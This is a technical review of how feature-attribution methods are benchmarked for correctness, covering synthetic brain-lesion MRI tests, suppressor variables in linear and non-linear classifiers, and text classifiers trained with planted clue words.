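Oliveira and colleagues took MRI slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five bright spots to each slice. The spots loosely resemble the white matter lesions that doctors find in ageing brains. All the lesions in a slice are either round or irregular, and the network has to identify which. Oliveira and colleagues defined the two shapes by comparing a lesion's area $A$ with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter $p$:

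$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A perfect circle scores 1. Round lesions score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Oliveira and colleagues did not use the more natural task of telling healthy brains from damaged ones, because it is hard to define which pixels an explanation should highlight in a healthy brain. They also decided against using real lesions marked by doctors, who can overlook informative features or mark irrelevant ones.

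They placed the lesions at random and balanced the two classes, so the rest of the scan should carry no information about the label, as premise 1 requires. The ground truth is the set of lesion pixels, which is a little less clear-cut than in GECO, where the word "she" identifies the class by itself. A single bright pixel does not show whether a lesion is round, because the shape depends on how all its pixels stand out against the surrounding tissue.

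The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network, which detects patterns by sliding small filters over an image. Its convolutional layers form five blocks. One version came pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Oliveira and colleagues pre-trained the other on 24,924 brain slices without lesions, labelled by the person's sex. They then fine-tuned both versions to five degrees on 2,500 slices with lesions. At the lowest degree, they trained only the block nearest the input and froze the others. At the highest, they trained the whole network. For each degree, they trained 15 networks with different random seeds and kept the most accurate.

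### Counting the top-scoring pixels

They applied eight attribution methods, including LRP and most of the gradient methods from the BERT test. Instead of mass accuracy, they used precision. If the lesions in a slice cover $n$ pixels, they took the $n$ pixels with the highest scores and calculated how many of them were in the ground truth $F$:

$$\mathrm{EP} = \frac{|\,\mathrm{Top}_n(s) \cap F\,|}{|F|}, \qquad n = |F|$$

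If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 top-scoring pixels fall inside them, precision is 0.75. A slice has 270 × 270 = 72,900 pixels, so random scores would give a precision of about 0.005.

Thousands of tiny stray scores on the background would lower mass accuracy but not precision, which ignores the size of the scores. But precision is stricter about omissions. Since all the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape, a network could classify the slice from just one of them. If there were four lesions, a faithful method would then highlight only that one, and precision could be as low as 0.25 even though the network and the method had both worked correctly. Oliveira and colleagues did observe that the attributions generally missed some of the lesions.

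They calculated precision on the 2,371 test images that they say every model classified correctly. "Every model" cannot include the least fine-tuned networks, because the photograph-trained networks with one trained block classified only about 75% of the 2,500 test images correctly, or about 1,875.

For comparison, Oliveira and colleagues scored two edge filters, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and an untrained VGG-16 with random weights. The untrained network was right half the time, as expected from guessing. Yet when applied to it, several methods, including LRP, DeepLift and input-times-gradient, gave higher scores to the lesions than to the rest of the image. The researchers suggest that this is because the lesions are bright. Input-times-gradient, for example, tends to give high scores to bright pixels, as it does to large word vectors, even if the network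 has learned nothing about them. A method's precision is therefore weak evidence of what a trained network relies on unless it is higher than the same method's precision on the untrained network.

### More accurate networks, less correct attributions

All the networks except the least fine-tuned ones were more than 90% accurate. Among these, the photograph-trained networks did better than the scan-trained ones, and the best came close to 100%. This is consistent with *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026), which found that specialised medical pre-training beats large general datasets only when it is closely aligned with the final task. Here the final task was telling women's brains from men's, which is not much like judging the shape of a lesion.

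Correctness generally rose with the amount of fine-tuning, though for some methods it levelled off or fell slightly when four of the five blocks were trained. With only one or two trained blocks, the photograph-trained networks had lower precision than the scan-trained ones under every attribution method. Results also varied greatly between images, and even highly accurate networks produced some very poor explanations.

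The gap was especially large for deconvolution, a method that passes a signal backwards through the network and keeps only its positive parts. On the photograph-trained networks, its highest scores formed a regular grid over the brain. No brain contains such a grid, so it is probably an artifact of the method. On scan-trained networks with more fine-tuning, deconvolution put more of its attribution on the lesions. The size of its error seems to have depended on the pre-training, even though the networks had the same architecture and task. This is a problem for comparisons between classifiers that assume the method's errors cancel.

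### Why accuracy has to be matched

Correctness also rose with the network's accuracy. For almost every combination of attribution method and pre-training data, the correlation between average precision and average accuracy was above 0.9. Each correlation appears to be calculated from only five points, one for each degree of fine-tuning. The least fine-tuned networks were far less accurate than the others, so they could account for much of the correlation. The connection is still plausible, because a network that has learned the task well should rely more on the lesions.

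Accuracy is therefore a confounder, as it was on GECO's subject-only data. A network may have more correct attributions because it learned the task better, regardless of what it kept from pre-training. Excluding misclassified images does not solve this, because a network that guesses between two classes will still classify about half the images correctly.

Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy, which meant choosing weaker ones. The table lists the selected networks' averages and learning rates.

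| Blocks fine-tuned | Accuracy, photographs (%) | Accuracy, scans (%) | Learning rate, photographs | Learning rate, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 80.6 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| All | 89.3 | 89.4 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

When the networks were matched for accuracy, the scan-trained ones had more correct attributions for every method. Their precision was about the same as that of the best scan-trained networks. The photograph-trained networks did much worse than more accurate ones trained on photographs, even though they classified almost 90% of the images correctly.

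The matched comparison is better evidence than the unmatched one, but it leaves several things uncontrolled. The networks with one trained block never reached the target accuracy, so their comparison remains unmatched. In the other comparisons, the photograph-trained networks were well below the best accuracy such networks can reach, while the scan-trained ones were closer to theirs. The photograph-trained networks also had learning rates roughly two to four times lower, so they may have stayed closer to their original weights. Some of the gap could come from incomplete fine-tuning, which a developer would normally avoid.

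The two kinds of pre-training also differ in more than subject matter. ImageNet is far larger than the scan dataset and has many categories instead of two, and the scan-trained networks had already been trained on the kind of background on which the lesions appear. Oliveira and colleagues did not train a network on the lesion task from random weights, so it is unclear whether pre-training on photographs made the attributions worse or pre-training on scans made them better.

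Two networks can be equally accurate but classify images for different reasons. *Source Matters* (2024) compared pre-training on ImageNet with pre-training on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images, for classifying X-rays and CT scans. According to a summary in *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024), the networks performed similarly, but those pre-trained on radiology images were generally more robust to shortcuts. A benchmark that compared only their accuracy would not detect this difference.

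### Unfamiliar features as a rival explanation

To explain why pre-training on photographs lowers the correctness of attributions on brain scans, Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the networks have internal features for objects that never occur in a brain, such as cats and dogs. Many attribution methods pass activity or gradients backwards through the network, so these leftover features could distort the scores.

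If that is all that happens, the network may classify by the lesions alone while the method assigns scores to other regions, and premise 3 fails. Alternatively, the network may respond to a fold in the brain because it looks like part of an animal. That would be residual bias, but not against anyone. Precision cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Oliveira and colleagues had pre-trained the scan-based networks to recognise sex, yet these networks had more correct attributions than those pre-trained on photographs. Learning about sex in pre-training evidently harmed correctness less than learning from photographs did. A low score for BERT could likewise reflect features suited to predicting masked words, rather than stereotypes about women and men.

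Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that their results challenge the common view that the simple patterns detected by a network's first layers are useful for any kind of image. This does not clearly follow, because by their description even the least fine-tuned networks had a trainable first block and frozen later blocks. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) offers their conclusion some support, however. It found that early layers pre-trained on ImageNet respond more strongly to medium and fine detail than those pre-trained on RadImageNet, and that fine-tuning leaves the response of early layers largely unchanged. The first block may therefore have kept its pre-trained response to detail although it was trainable.

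*Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (Molnár, Szabó and Horváth, 2025) shows more cleanly that pre-training can leave such traces. Its networks take three consecutive grayscale slices from microscope images of brain tissue and outline structures in the middle one. A network pre-trained on photographs expects red, green and blue channels, so researchers usually feed it one slice through each. The slices before and after the middle one provide the same kind of context, so they should matter equally.

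The two outer slices did not matter equally to the networks pre-trained on photographs. On one dataset, the distance between the two slices' attributions was 30.6, compared with 9.6 for networks trained from random weights. When Molnár and colleagues copied the pre-trained weights for the green channel into all three channels before fine-tuning, the distance fell to 0.3. The quality of the outlines hardly changed, going from 0.936 to 0.935 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

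The imbalance also appeared under occlusion, where it fell from 22.2 to 9.8. Since occlusion tests the output directly, the networks probably relied on the slices unequally. This is good evidence that attributions can reveal residual bias, because Molnár and colleagues changed only the suspected cause and kept the rest of the pre-training. Wilming and colleagues did not isolate the cause in this way when they retrained BERT's embeddings. But the bias concerns colour channels, and some imbalance was present even without pre-training.

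Low scores can also come from a poor fit between the attribution method and the type of image. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested this on about 45,000 brain scans. They cite the lesion benchmark among earlier tests limited by their scale or by unrealistic changes to the images, although the two studies share two authors. They altered what the network had to predict instead of altering the scans. A network predicting the volume of the hippocampus could estimate it from the size of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, because the two are correlated. Attribution to the ventricles would then be ambiguous, because the network might be using them or the method might be wrong. Siegel and colleagues therefore subtracted from each measurement the variation it shared with the rest of the brain. When they removed the target region from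 the scans, the networks' predictions became almost worthless ($R^2 \approx 0$), which directly checks premise 1.

On these tasks, LRP with its standard settings highlighted large areas unrelated to the target. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, often missed the target altogether. Both did well on photographs, though. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did best on the scans but relatively poorly on photographs.

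Siegel and colleagues treat any attribution outside the target as a failure of the method, because nothing outside the target is informative. Wilming and colleagues interpret a similar observation in text as a sign of bias in the model. Siegel and colleagues have stronger grounds for their interpretation, since SmoothGrad located the targets in the same networks on which LRP and GradCAM failed. However, removing the target shows that the network needs it without showing that the network ignores everything else. A network may need a lesion and still use the surrounding tissue as a suppressor, to cancel out the background.

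## Suppressor variables: accurate classifiers that fail the correctness test

The background of a photograph can help a classifier even if it is unrelated to the object in front. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) give the example of a background that shows how bright the scene is, which a classifier can use to correct the brightness of the object. Such a feature is a suppressor variable, and any attribution to it lowers the correctness score because it is unrelated to the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out that even a watermark that overlaps the object could be a suppressor.

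Brain imaging researchers often read a linear model's weights as a map of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised the problem with this reading in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A sensor that records only noise can get a large weight because the model uses it to subtract that noise from another sensor. So premise 2, that an unbiased model would rely only on the ground-truth features, is false for some of the best models.

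### A perfect classifier with a mass accuracy of 0.5

Suppose that the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that a classifier receives two numbers,

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $n$ is standard normal noise. A classifier that had only $x_2$ would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The ground truth is therefore $x_1$.

The model $x_1 - x_2$ is always right, because the noise cancels and leaves $y$. Its weights are 1 and −1, so an attribution method based on the size of the weights gives half the total to each feature, and mass accuracy is 0.5. A model that uses $x_1$ alone has a mass accuracy of 1.0 but is right only 84% of the time, because the noise is sometimes large enough to change the sign of $x_1$.

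Suppose there is also a feature $x_3$, which is standard normal noise unrelated to anything else, and that a model learned in pre-training to add it to $x_1$. The model $x_1 + x_3$ has a mass accuracy of 0.5, the same as the perfect model, but it is right only 76% of the time. Here the misplaced attribution does reflect a harmful leftover association. A developer therefore could not tell from the score alone whether a model needed fixing.

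Accuracy does separate the two cases. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the perfect model's accuracy from 100% to 84%, while setting $x_3$ to zero raises the other model's accuracy from 76% to 84%.

The exact score also depends partly on the arbitrary choice of units. If $x_2$ recorded the noise at half strength, the perfect model would need a weight of −2 to cancel it, and mass accuracy would fall to one third. With input-times-gradient, the score also changes from one input to the next. When $y$ is +1 and $n$ is −1, $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is −1, so all of the attribution goes to the suppressor and mass accuracy is 0, even though the model classifies the input correctly.

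Anyone who knows $x_1$ can use $x_2$ to work out $y$ exactly, so $x_2$ does carry information about the label when combined with $x_1$. Premise 1 holds for features taken one at a time and fails for combinations of them, but on either reading misplaced attribution does not imply bias.

### A diagnosis that ought to take sex into account

Suppressors can include attributes that an auditor would worry about, such as sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in women and men, and a physiological marker for it whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the decision may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease.

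The correctness score could be very misleading here. Suppose the marker is 10 in healthy women and 14 in healthy men, and the disease adds 2. For a model that ignores sex and uses a single cut-off, the best choice is 11 or 15. At 11, it diagnoses every healthy man as ill, and at 15, it misses every woman who has the disease. All of its attribution falls on the marker, so its mass accuracy is perfect. A model that corrects for sex classifies everyone correctly but gets a lower score.

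*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove related variance from other, informative features. Attribution to sex is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but not yet evidence that it treats anyone unfairly.

### Which attribution methods highlight suppressors

The problem is not limited to methods that read off the weights. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that a range of methods give in a more general version of the two-feature problem. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ depends on the label. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

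$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that scales the weights. Whenever the noise is correlated, then, the best classifier uses $x_2$. In one of the settings they plot ($c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$), that classifier is right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for $x_1$ alone, and its weights are almost equal in size.

| Method | How it scores a feature | Suppressor's score when $c \neq 0$ |
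|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | weight in the model or in a local linear copy | proportional to $w_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | gradients collected on the way from a baseline | not zero |
| SHAP | average effect of adding the feature | not zero |
| Permutation importance | rise in error when the feature's values are shuffled | $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Pixel flipping | rise in error when the feature is removed | $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
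| Partial dependence | output averaged over the other features | $w_2x_2$ |
| Counterfactuals | smallest change to the input that reverses the decision | the change includes $x_2$ |
| Pattern | covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| FIRM, M-plots | how the average output varies with the feature in real data | 0 |
| Shapley values of $R^2$ | share of the explained variation in the label | 0, if calculated from the full model only |

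Wilming and colleagues say the zeros come from using the training data, including its correlations. But using the data is not enough by itself, because they show that SHAP gives the suppressor a nonzero score whether or not it accounts for correlations.

In the simple example, when $y$ is +1 and $n$ is 0, the variant that respects correlations gives $x_1$ a score of 0.88 and $x_2$ a score of 0.12. It gives $x_2$ some credit because an $x_1$ of 1 leaves some doubt about the label, and learning that the noise was zero removes it. The variant that ignores correlations gives $x_2$, the suppressor, a score of 0 for this input. So the variant that respects correlations does worse on data-centric correctness, even though it is the one meant to be true to the data.

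The pixel-flipping result is awkward for anyone who checks attributions by their faithfulness, because pixel flipping works like erasure. An attribution method can do well on such a test because it highlights suppressors. Wilming and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test, but it could equally support the test, since removing $x_2$ does make the classifier worse.

The same happens with trained classifiers. For the benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each. A signal that depended on the label occupied the upper left and lower left of each image. A distractor unrelated to the label occupied the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. With the strongest signal, logistic regression classified almost every image correctly.

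Pattern and FIRM then separated the signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly. LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Permutation importance and LRP assigned much more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

### Non-linear classifiers and smoothed backgrounds

Linear models are a small part of machine learning, so Clark and colleagues built harder tests. The tests consist of four problems that use 64 × 64 pixel images of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The pixels of the shapes are the ground truth.

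- In the linear problem, a T in one corner indicates one class and an L in the opposite corner indicates the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same shapes but multiplies them into the background instead of adding them.
- In the rigid problem, the shapes move and rotate.
- In the XOR problem, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

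Each problem comes with three backgrounds (independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs), and each of the twelve datasets has 40,000 images. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape are suppressors, which a network can use to estimate the noise on top of the shape.

Clark and colleagues adjusted the weight of the shapes, which ranges from 0 to 1, until the networks were at least 80% accurate on average. The table gives the resulting weight and the accuracy of a fully connected network and a convolutional one.

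| Problem | Weight, independent noise | Accuracy (%) | Weight, smoothed noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 87.9 / 90.1 | 0.02 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 85.8 / 100.0 | 0.04 | 89.2 / 98.5 |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 88.9 / 100.0 | 0.375 | 99.5 / 100.0 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 |

On the linear problem, the networks were more accurate with smoothed noise even though the shapes were fainter, as one would expect if they used the background to remove noise. Yet across sixteen attribution methods, correctness was lower with smoothed noise in most cases. The share of attribution on the shapes fell most clearly in the rigid problem. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly every method on the rigid and XOR problems.

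These comparisons are imperfect because the strength of the shapes changed along with the background in every problem but XOR. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, later held the strength fixed on the XOR problem and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. All the existing methods they compared became less correct. This makes suppression a more likely cause, although it doesn't show directly that the networks used the background.

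Architecture also affected attribution correctness. On the rigid problem with smoothed noise, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but their attributions differed greatly in correctness. This is another reason to be cautious about GECOBench's comparison between BERT and a much smaller network.

The XOR problem also complicates the definition of ground truth. Each shape is light in half the images of both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The shapes would therefore be as unimportant as the background under the strict statistical association property. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features that are associated with the label "by construction". This choice is reasonable, but it means that separating the shapes from the suppressors relies on the experimenters' knowledge of how they made the images, because a statistical test on single pixels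 can't do it.

### Correcting the scores with the training data

The oldest remedy is the Pattern method from Haufe and colleagues. Instead of a feature's weight, it uses the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ outputs $y$, which has covariance 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so the method gives the suppressor zero attribution. Applying the method to all three models from the example, with all three features in the data, gives less reassuring results.

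| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mass accuracy from weights | Mass accuracy from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $x_1$ | 84 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| $x_1 + x_3$ | 76 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The covariances rank the models by accuracy, but the model that uses only $x_1$ now loses a third of its score because of $x_2$. The noise in $x_1$ makes that model's output correlate with $x_2$. The perfect model gets a perfect score because its output equals the label, so that output has zero covariance with any feature unrelated to the label, however the model computes it.

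This would matter on GECO's all-words data, where every trained version of BERT is right more than 98% of the time, so the covariance between "kitchen" and the predicted class would be close to zero for all of them. To reveal a stereotype, the calculation would have to use the classifier's confidence, which "kitchen" might still shift a little.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model $w$ around the input, as LIME does. It then takes training examples near that input, calculates the linear model's output $\tilde y$ for each, and replaces the weights with

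$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where nearby examples count for more and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few of them. They use $\tilde y$ rather than the true label because the true label would explain the task instead of the model.

In the paper's toy problem, the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, and the inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and the suppressor $x_3 = d$. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. At a point where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor gets a quarter of the attribution. PatternLocal changes the scores to (1, 2, 0). This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which would differ within a narrow neighbourhood. In simulation, the suppressor's score was almost zero.

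On the images from *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid problems, except that edge filters matched or beat it on the rigid problem with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested it on the artificial brain lesions that Oliveira and colleagues designed, where it put about 3% of its attribution on the lesions, compared with 11% for integrated gradients. They suspect the cause was many weak scores spread across the image.

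Among attributions scoring above 0.9 on a scale up to 1, PatternLocal's lay closest to the lesions on average. But 17% of them fell on the lesions themselves, compared with 46% for integrated gradients. The 46% figure varied enormously between images. The conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" is therefore too strong for the brain scans.

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on a validation set to bring the attributions as close as possible to the ground truth, which an auditor looking for an unknown bias usually wouldn't have. PatternLocal also assumes that positions correspond across examples, as they do in brain scans. The fourth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the fourth word of another, so PatternLocal would need some other representation of text.

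### Why "aunt" may be necessary context

Wilming and colleagues say that GECO's subject-only task requires a deeper understanding of a sentence's context and structure. They also use the task to see whether a model focuses on irrelevant parts of the sentence. These two aims conflict if a model needs words outside the ground truth to understand the structure.

Across the dataset, "her" is a good clue that the subject is female, but in the invented sentence "He greets his aunt and her daughter," it refers to the aunt. A classifier can use "aunt" to discount "her." "Her" corresponds to the numerical example's $x_1$, a signal mixed with noise, and "aunt" corresponds to $x_2$.

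The female version is "She greets her aunt and her daughter". The ground truth includes the first "her" but not the second, and a classifier needs the words between them to tell them apart.

A classifier that has learned to find the subject's own pronoun could do without "aunt", so attribution to "aunt" does not prove that the classifier needs it. A better test would be to replace "aunt" with "neighbour" in many sentences. If the classifier becomes less confident in the right answer, "aunt" was useful context. If it becomes more confident, "aunt" was a hindrance, and a leftover association becomes a plausible explanation.

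The GECOBench results are compatible with suppression. On the subject-only data, the small network without pre-training had the lowest accuracy of the trained models, yet its attributions were more correct than BERT's. In this respect, the small network resembles the model that uses $x_1$ alone. Pre-training may have taught BERT enough grammar to make good use of other words, which would lower its correctness score on the benchmark. This is only a possibility, since the two networks differ in many other ways.

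### The case for showing suppressors

So far, attribution to a suppressor has counted as an error, but it is correct if explanations are meant to be faithful to the model, because $x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$. If the sensor for $x_2$ broke and produced unrelated noise of the same strength, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 76%, the same as that of the model with the harmful association. An engineer responsible for the system needs to know about that dependence, and an explanation that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would hide it.

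Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging. But they argue that one cannot interpret this influence without the data, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary together, and changing one alone produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. This is a fair warning about tests that alter one feature at a time. However, broken sensors and changed conditions also produce such inputs, and are often the reason for testing a model.

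I think the disagreement is mostly about what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue with a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The surgeon needs to know where a function originates, so an explanation that highlights a noise sensor could be dangerous. The device has to read the signal accurately, so its designers would want to keep the noise sensor. Data-centric correctness suits the surgeon, or a scientist looking for signs of a disease. Faithfulness suits the designers, as well as an auditor who needs to know that a model uses sex before asking whether the use is justified.

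Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two standards by keeping only the features that are associated with the label and that an attribution method highlights. In the numerical example, this leaves $x_1$ for all three models. That would suit the scientist, but it would remove $x_3$, the one feature the auditor hoped to find.

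## Text classifiers with planted clue words

GECOBench has no independent record of the words each classifier uses, so it cannot distinguish a biased classifier from a faulty attribution method. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a clue word in the training data and confirming that the trained model uses it before they check whether the attributions highlight it. If the attributions miss a word that the model depends on, the attribution method is wrong, so these experiments test premise 3 separately from the other two.

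### How to plant a clue and check that the model uses it

Film-review classifiers sometimes rely on phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021; final conference version 2022) examines which attribution methods would reveal such a shortcut to a developer. It uses three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

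The researchers added 20% more examples to each dataset. Each new example was a copy of a randomly chosen text with clue words inserted at random positions, and the clue alone determined its label. The clue words were invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that did not appear in the original data. There were three types of clue.

- With a single-word clue, "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
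- With a word in context, "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if another special word is also in the text.
- With an ordered pair, both words are present and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two-word clues, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that a model could not rely on either word alone.

They then ran two checks on a test set in which every text contained a clue. Models trained with the clues had to classify almost every text correctly, and their accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data had to do no better than guessing, and they scored 50%. Together, the checks show that the clue is both necessary and sufficient for the right answer. Planting the clue lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

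Mixing ordinary and altered texts also rules out the one-cue strategy that could distort scores on GECO. A classifier cannot check only for "#1" and assign everything else to class 0, because a glowing review without "#1" is negative if it contains "#0" and positive if it contains no clue.

### The best method changes with the model and the clue

Bastings and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. They scored the methods by precision, as Oliveira and colleagues did, but used clue words instead of brain lesion pixels. They also calculated mean rank, which is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find the whole clue.

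These are the precisions on the long film reviews, where random scores would give 0.01 or less. L2 and mean both reduce the hundreds of components in a word's gradient to a single score. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared components, and mean is their average.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
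|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, the L2 gradient clearly performed best, with a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and clue. Other researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against a class. On the LSTM, it found only about half of each two-word clue, and its precision on toxic comments was only 0.37 even for a single-word clue. Input-times-gradient was perfect on the LSTM's single-word clues, but this did not predict its performance on two-word clues.

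A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT with short sentences and a single-word clue, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with a baseline of BERT's mask token. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference. Bastings and colleagues report only one training run for each model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

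The low scores for some methods seem to come partly from the sign of the word scores. On the short sentences, the mean gradient ranked the single clue word first 41% of the time, yet the word's mean rank was 12. In the other 59% of cases, its average rank must therefore have been about 20, near the bottom of a sentence of about 20 tokens. So the method apparently responded to the clue but often gave it a large negative score. GECOBench also sums the components of each word's gradient but then drops the sign, which would probably move such a word back to the top. The low precision of input-times-gradient on BERT has a similar pattern, so it doesn't show that GECOBench's scores from the same method are equally poor.

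### Reassigning labels so that only the clue can explain accuracy

A model that can already solve a task may ignore a planted clue. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a test in which the background of a picture indicated its class, and attribution methods highlighted the background. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on the same dog-and-bird images could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or from the background alone, so high accuracy did not show that the network needed the background. *UNMASK* (2026) makes a similar point about text classifiers, which may use only some of the misleading features in their training data. After searching for correlations, researchers therefore have to test which ones the classifier relies on.

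Zhou and colleagues, whose paper also had its conference publication in 2022, solve the problem by weakening every other feature. With two classes, they keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then plant a clue that matches the new label. A model that ignores the clue can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

and any reliable accuracy above $p^*$ must come from the clue. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the original content is useless. If a model then gets 95% of 200 test images right, luck is not a serious explanation, since the probability of doing that by guessing is less than 1 in $10^{40}$.

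The ground truth also includes the absence of a clue. If only positive images have a watermark, a network can classify an image as negative because the corner where the watermark would be is empty. The ground truth is therefore every region where a clue could appear, whether or not the image has one.

For images, they trained 100 networks from random weights to classify similar bird species after randomly reassigning the labels. The planted clue was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all of their attribution should have been in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its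 absence.

Zhou and colleagues ran the text experiment on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, then trained an LSTM with an attention layer, which weights each word when forming a summary of the review. Some researchers read these weights as attributions. Because the labels were random, the network could only reach its accuracy of more than 97% by using the articles. Yet articles received just 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% of the attention on average.

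In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review indicated the label and those in the other half were meaningless. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, the meaningless articles about 12.6%, and all other words 75.4%. An LSTM passes information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the network could have learned about "the" from the vector of the word after it. That would explain how it used the articles while giving them little attention, and it is a good reason not to treat attention as a measure of how much the network used each original word.

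Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. The models mostly selected articles, as they should, but in the harder version they included many meaningless articles. A reader of the explanation could not tell that the classifier ignored these.

### What a verified clue adds, and what it costs

If an experimenter marks "She" as the right answer and the attribution highlights another word, the model may have used a different word from the one marked. That explanation is much less plausible if the model's accuracy depends on the planted clue and the attribution still highlights another word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, singles out the protocol of Bastings and colleagues because it provides a controlled ground truth for which words a model relies on,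 which human annotations cannot.

GECO's all-words data already provides part of this guarantee. Since each sentence appears in every class, a classifier that is 99% accurate must be using the altered words, but it may also be using "kitchen". High accuracy limits how often another word can change the decision, but does little to limit how far that word can shift the classifier's confidence. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' networks, so they are slightly too strict in expecting almost all attribution to fall on the clue.

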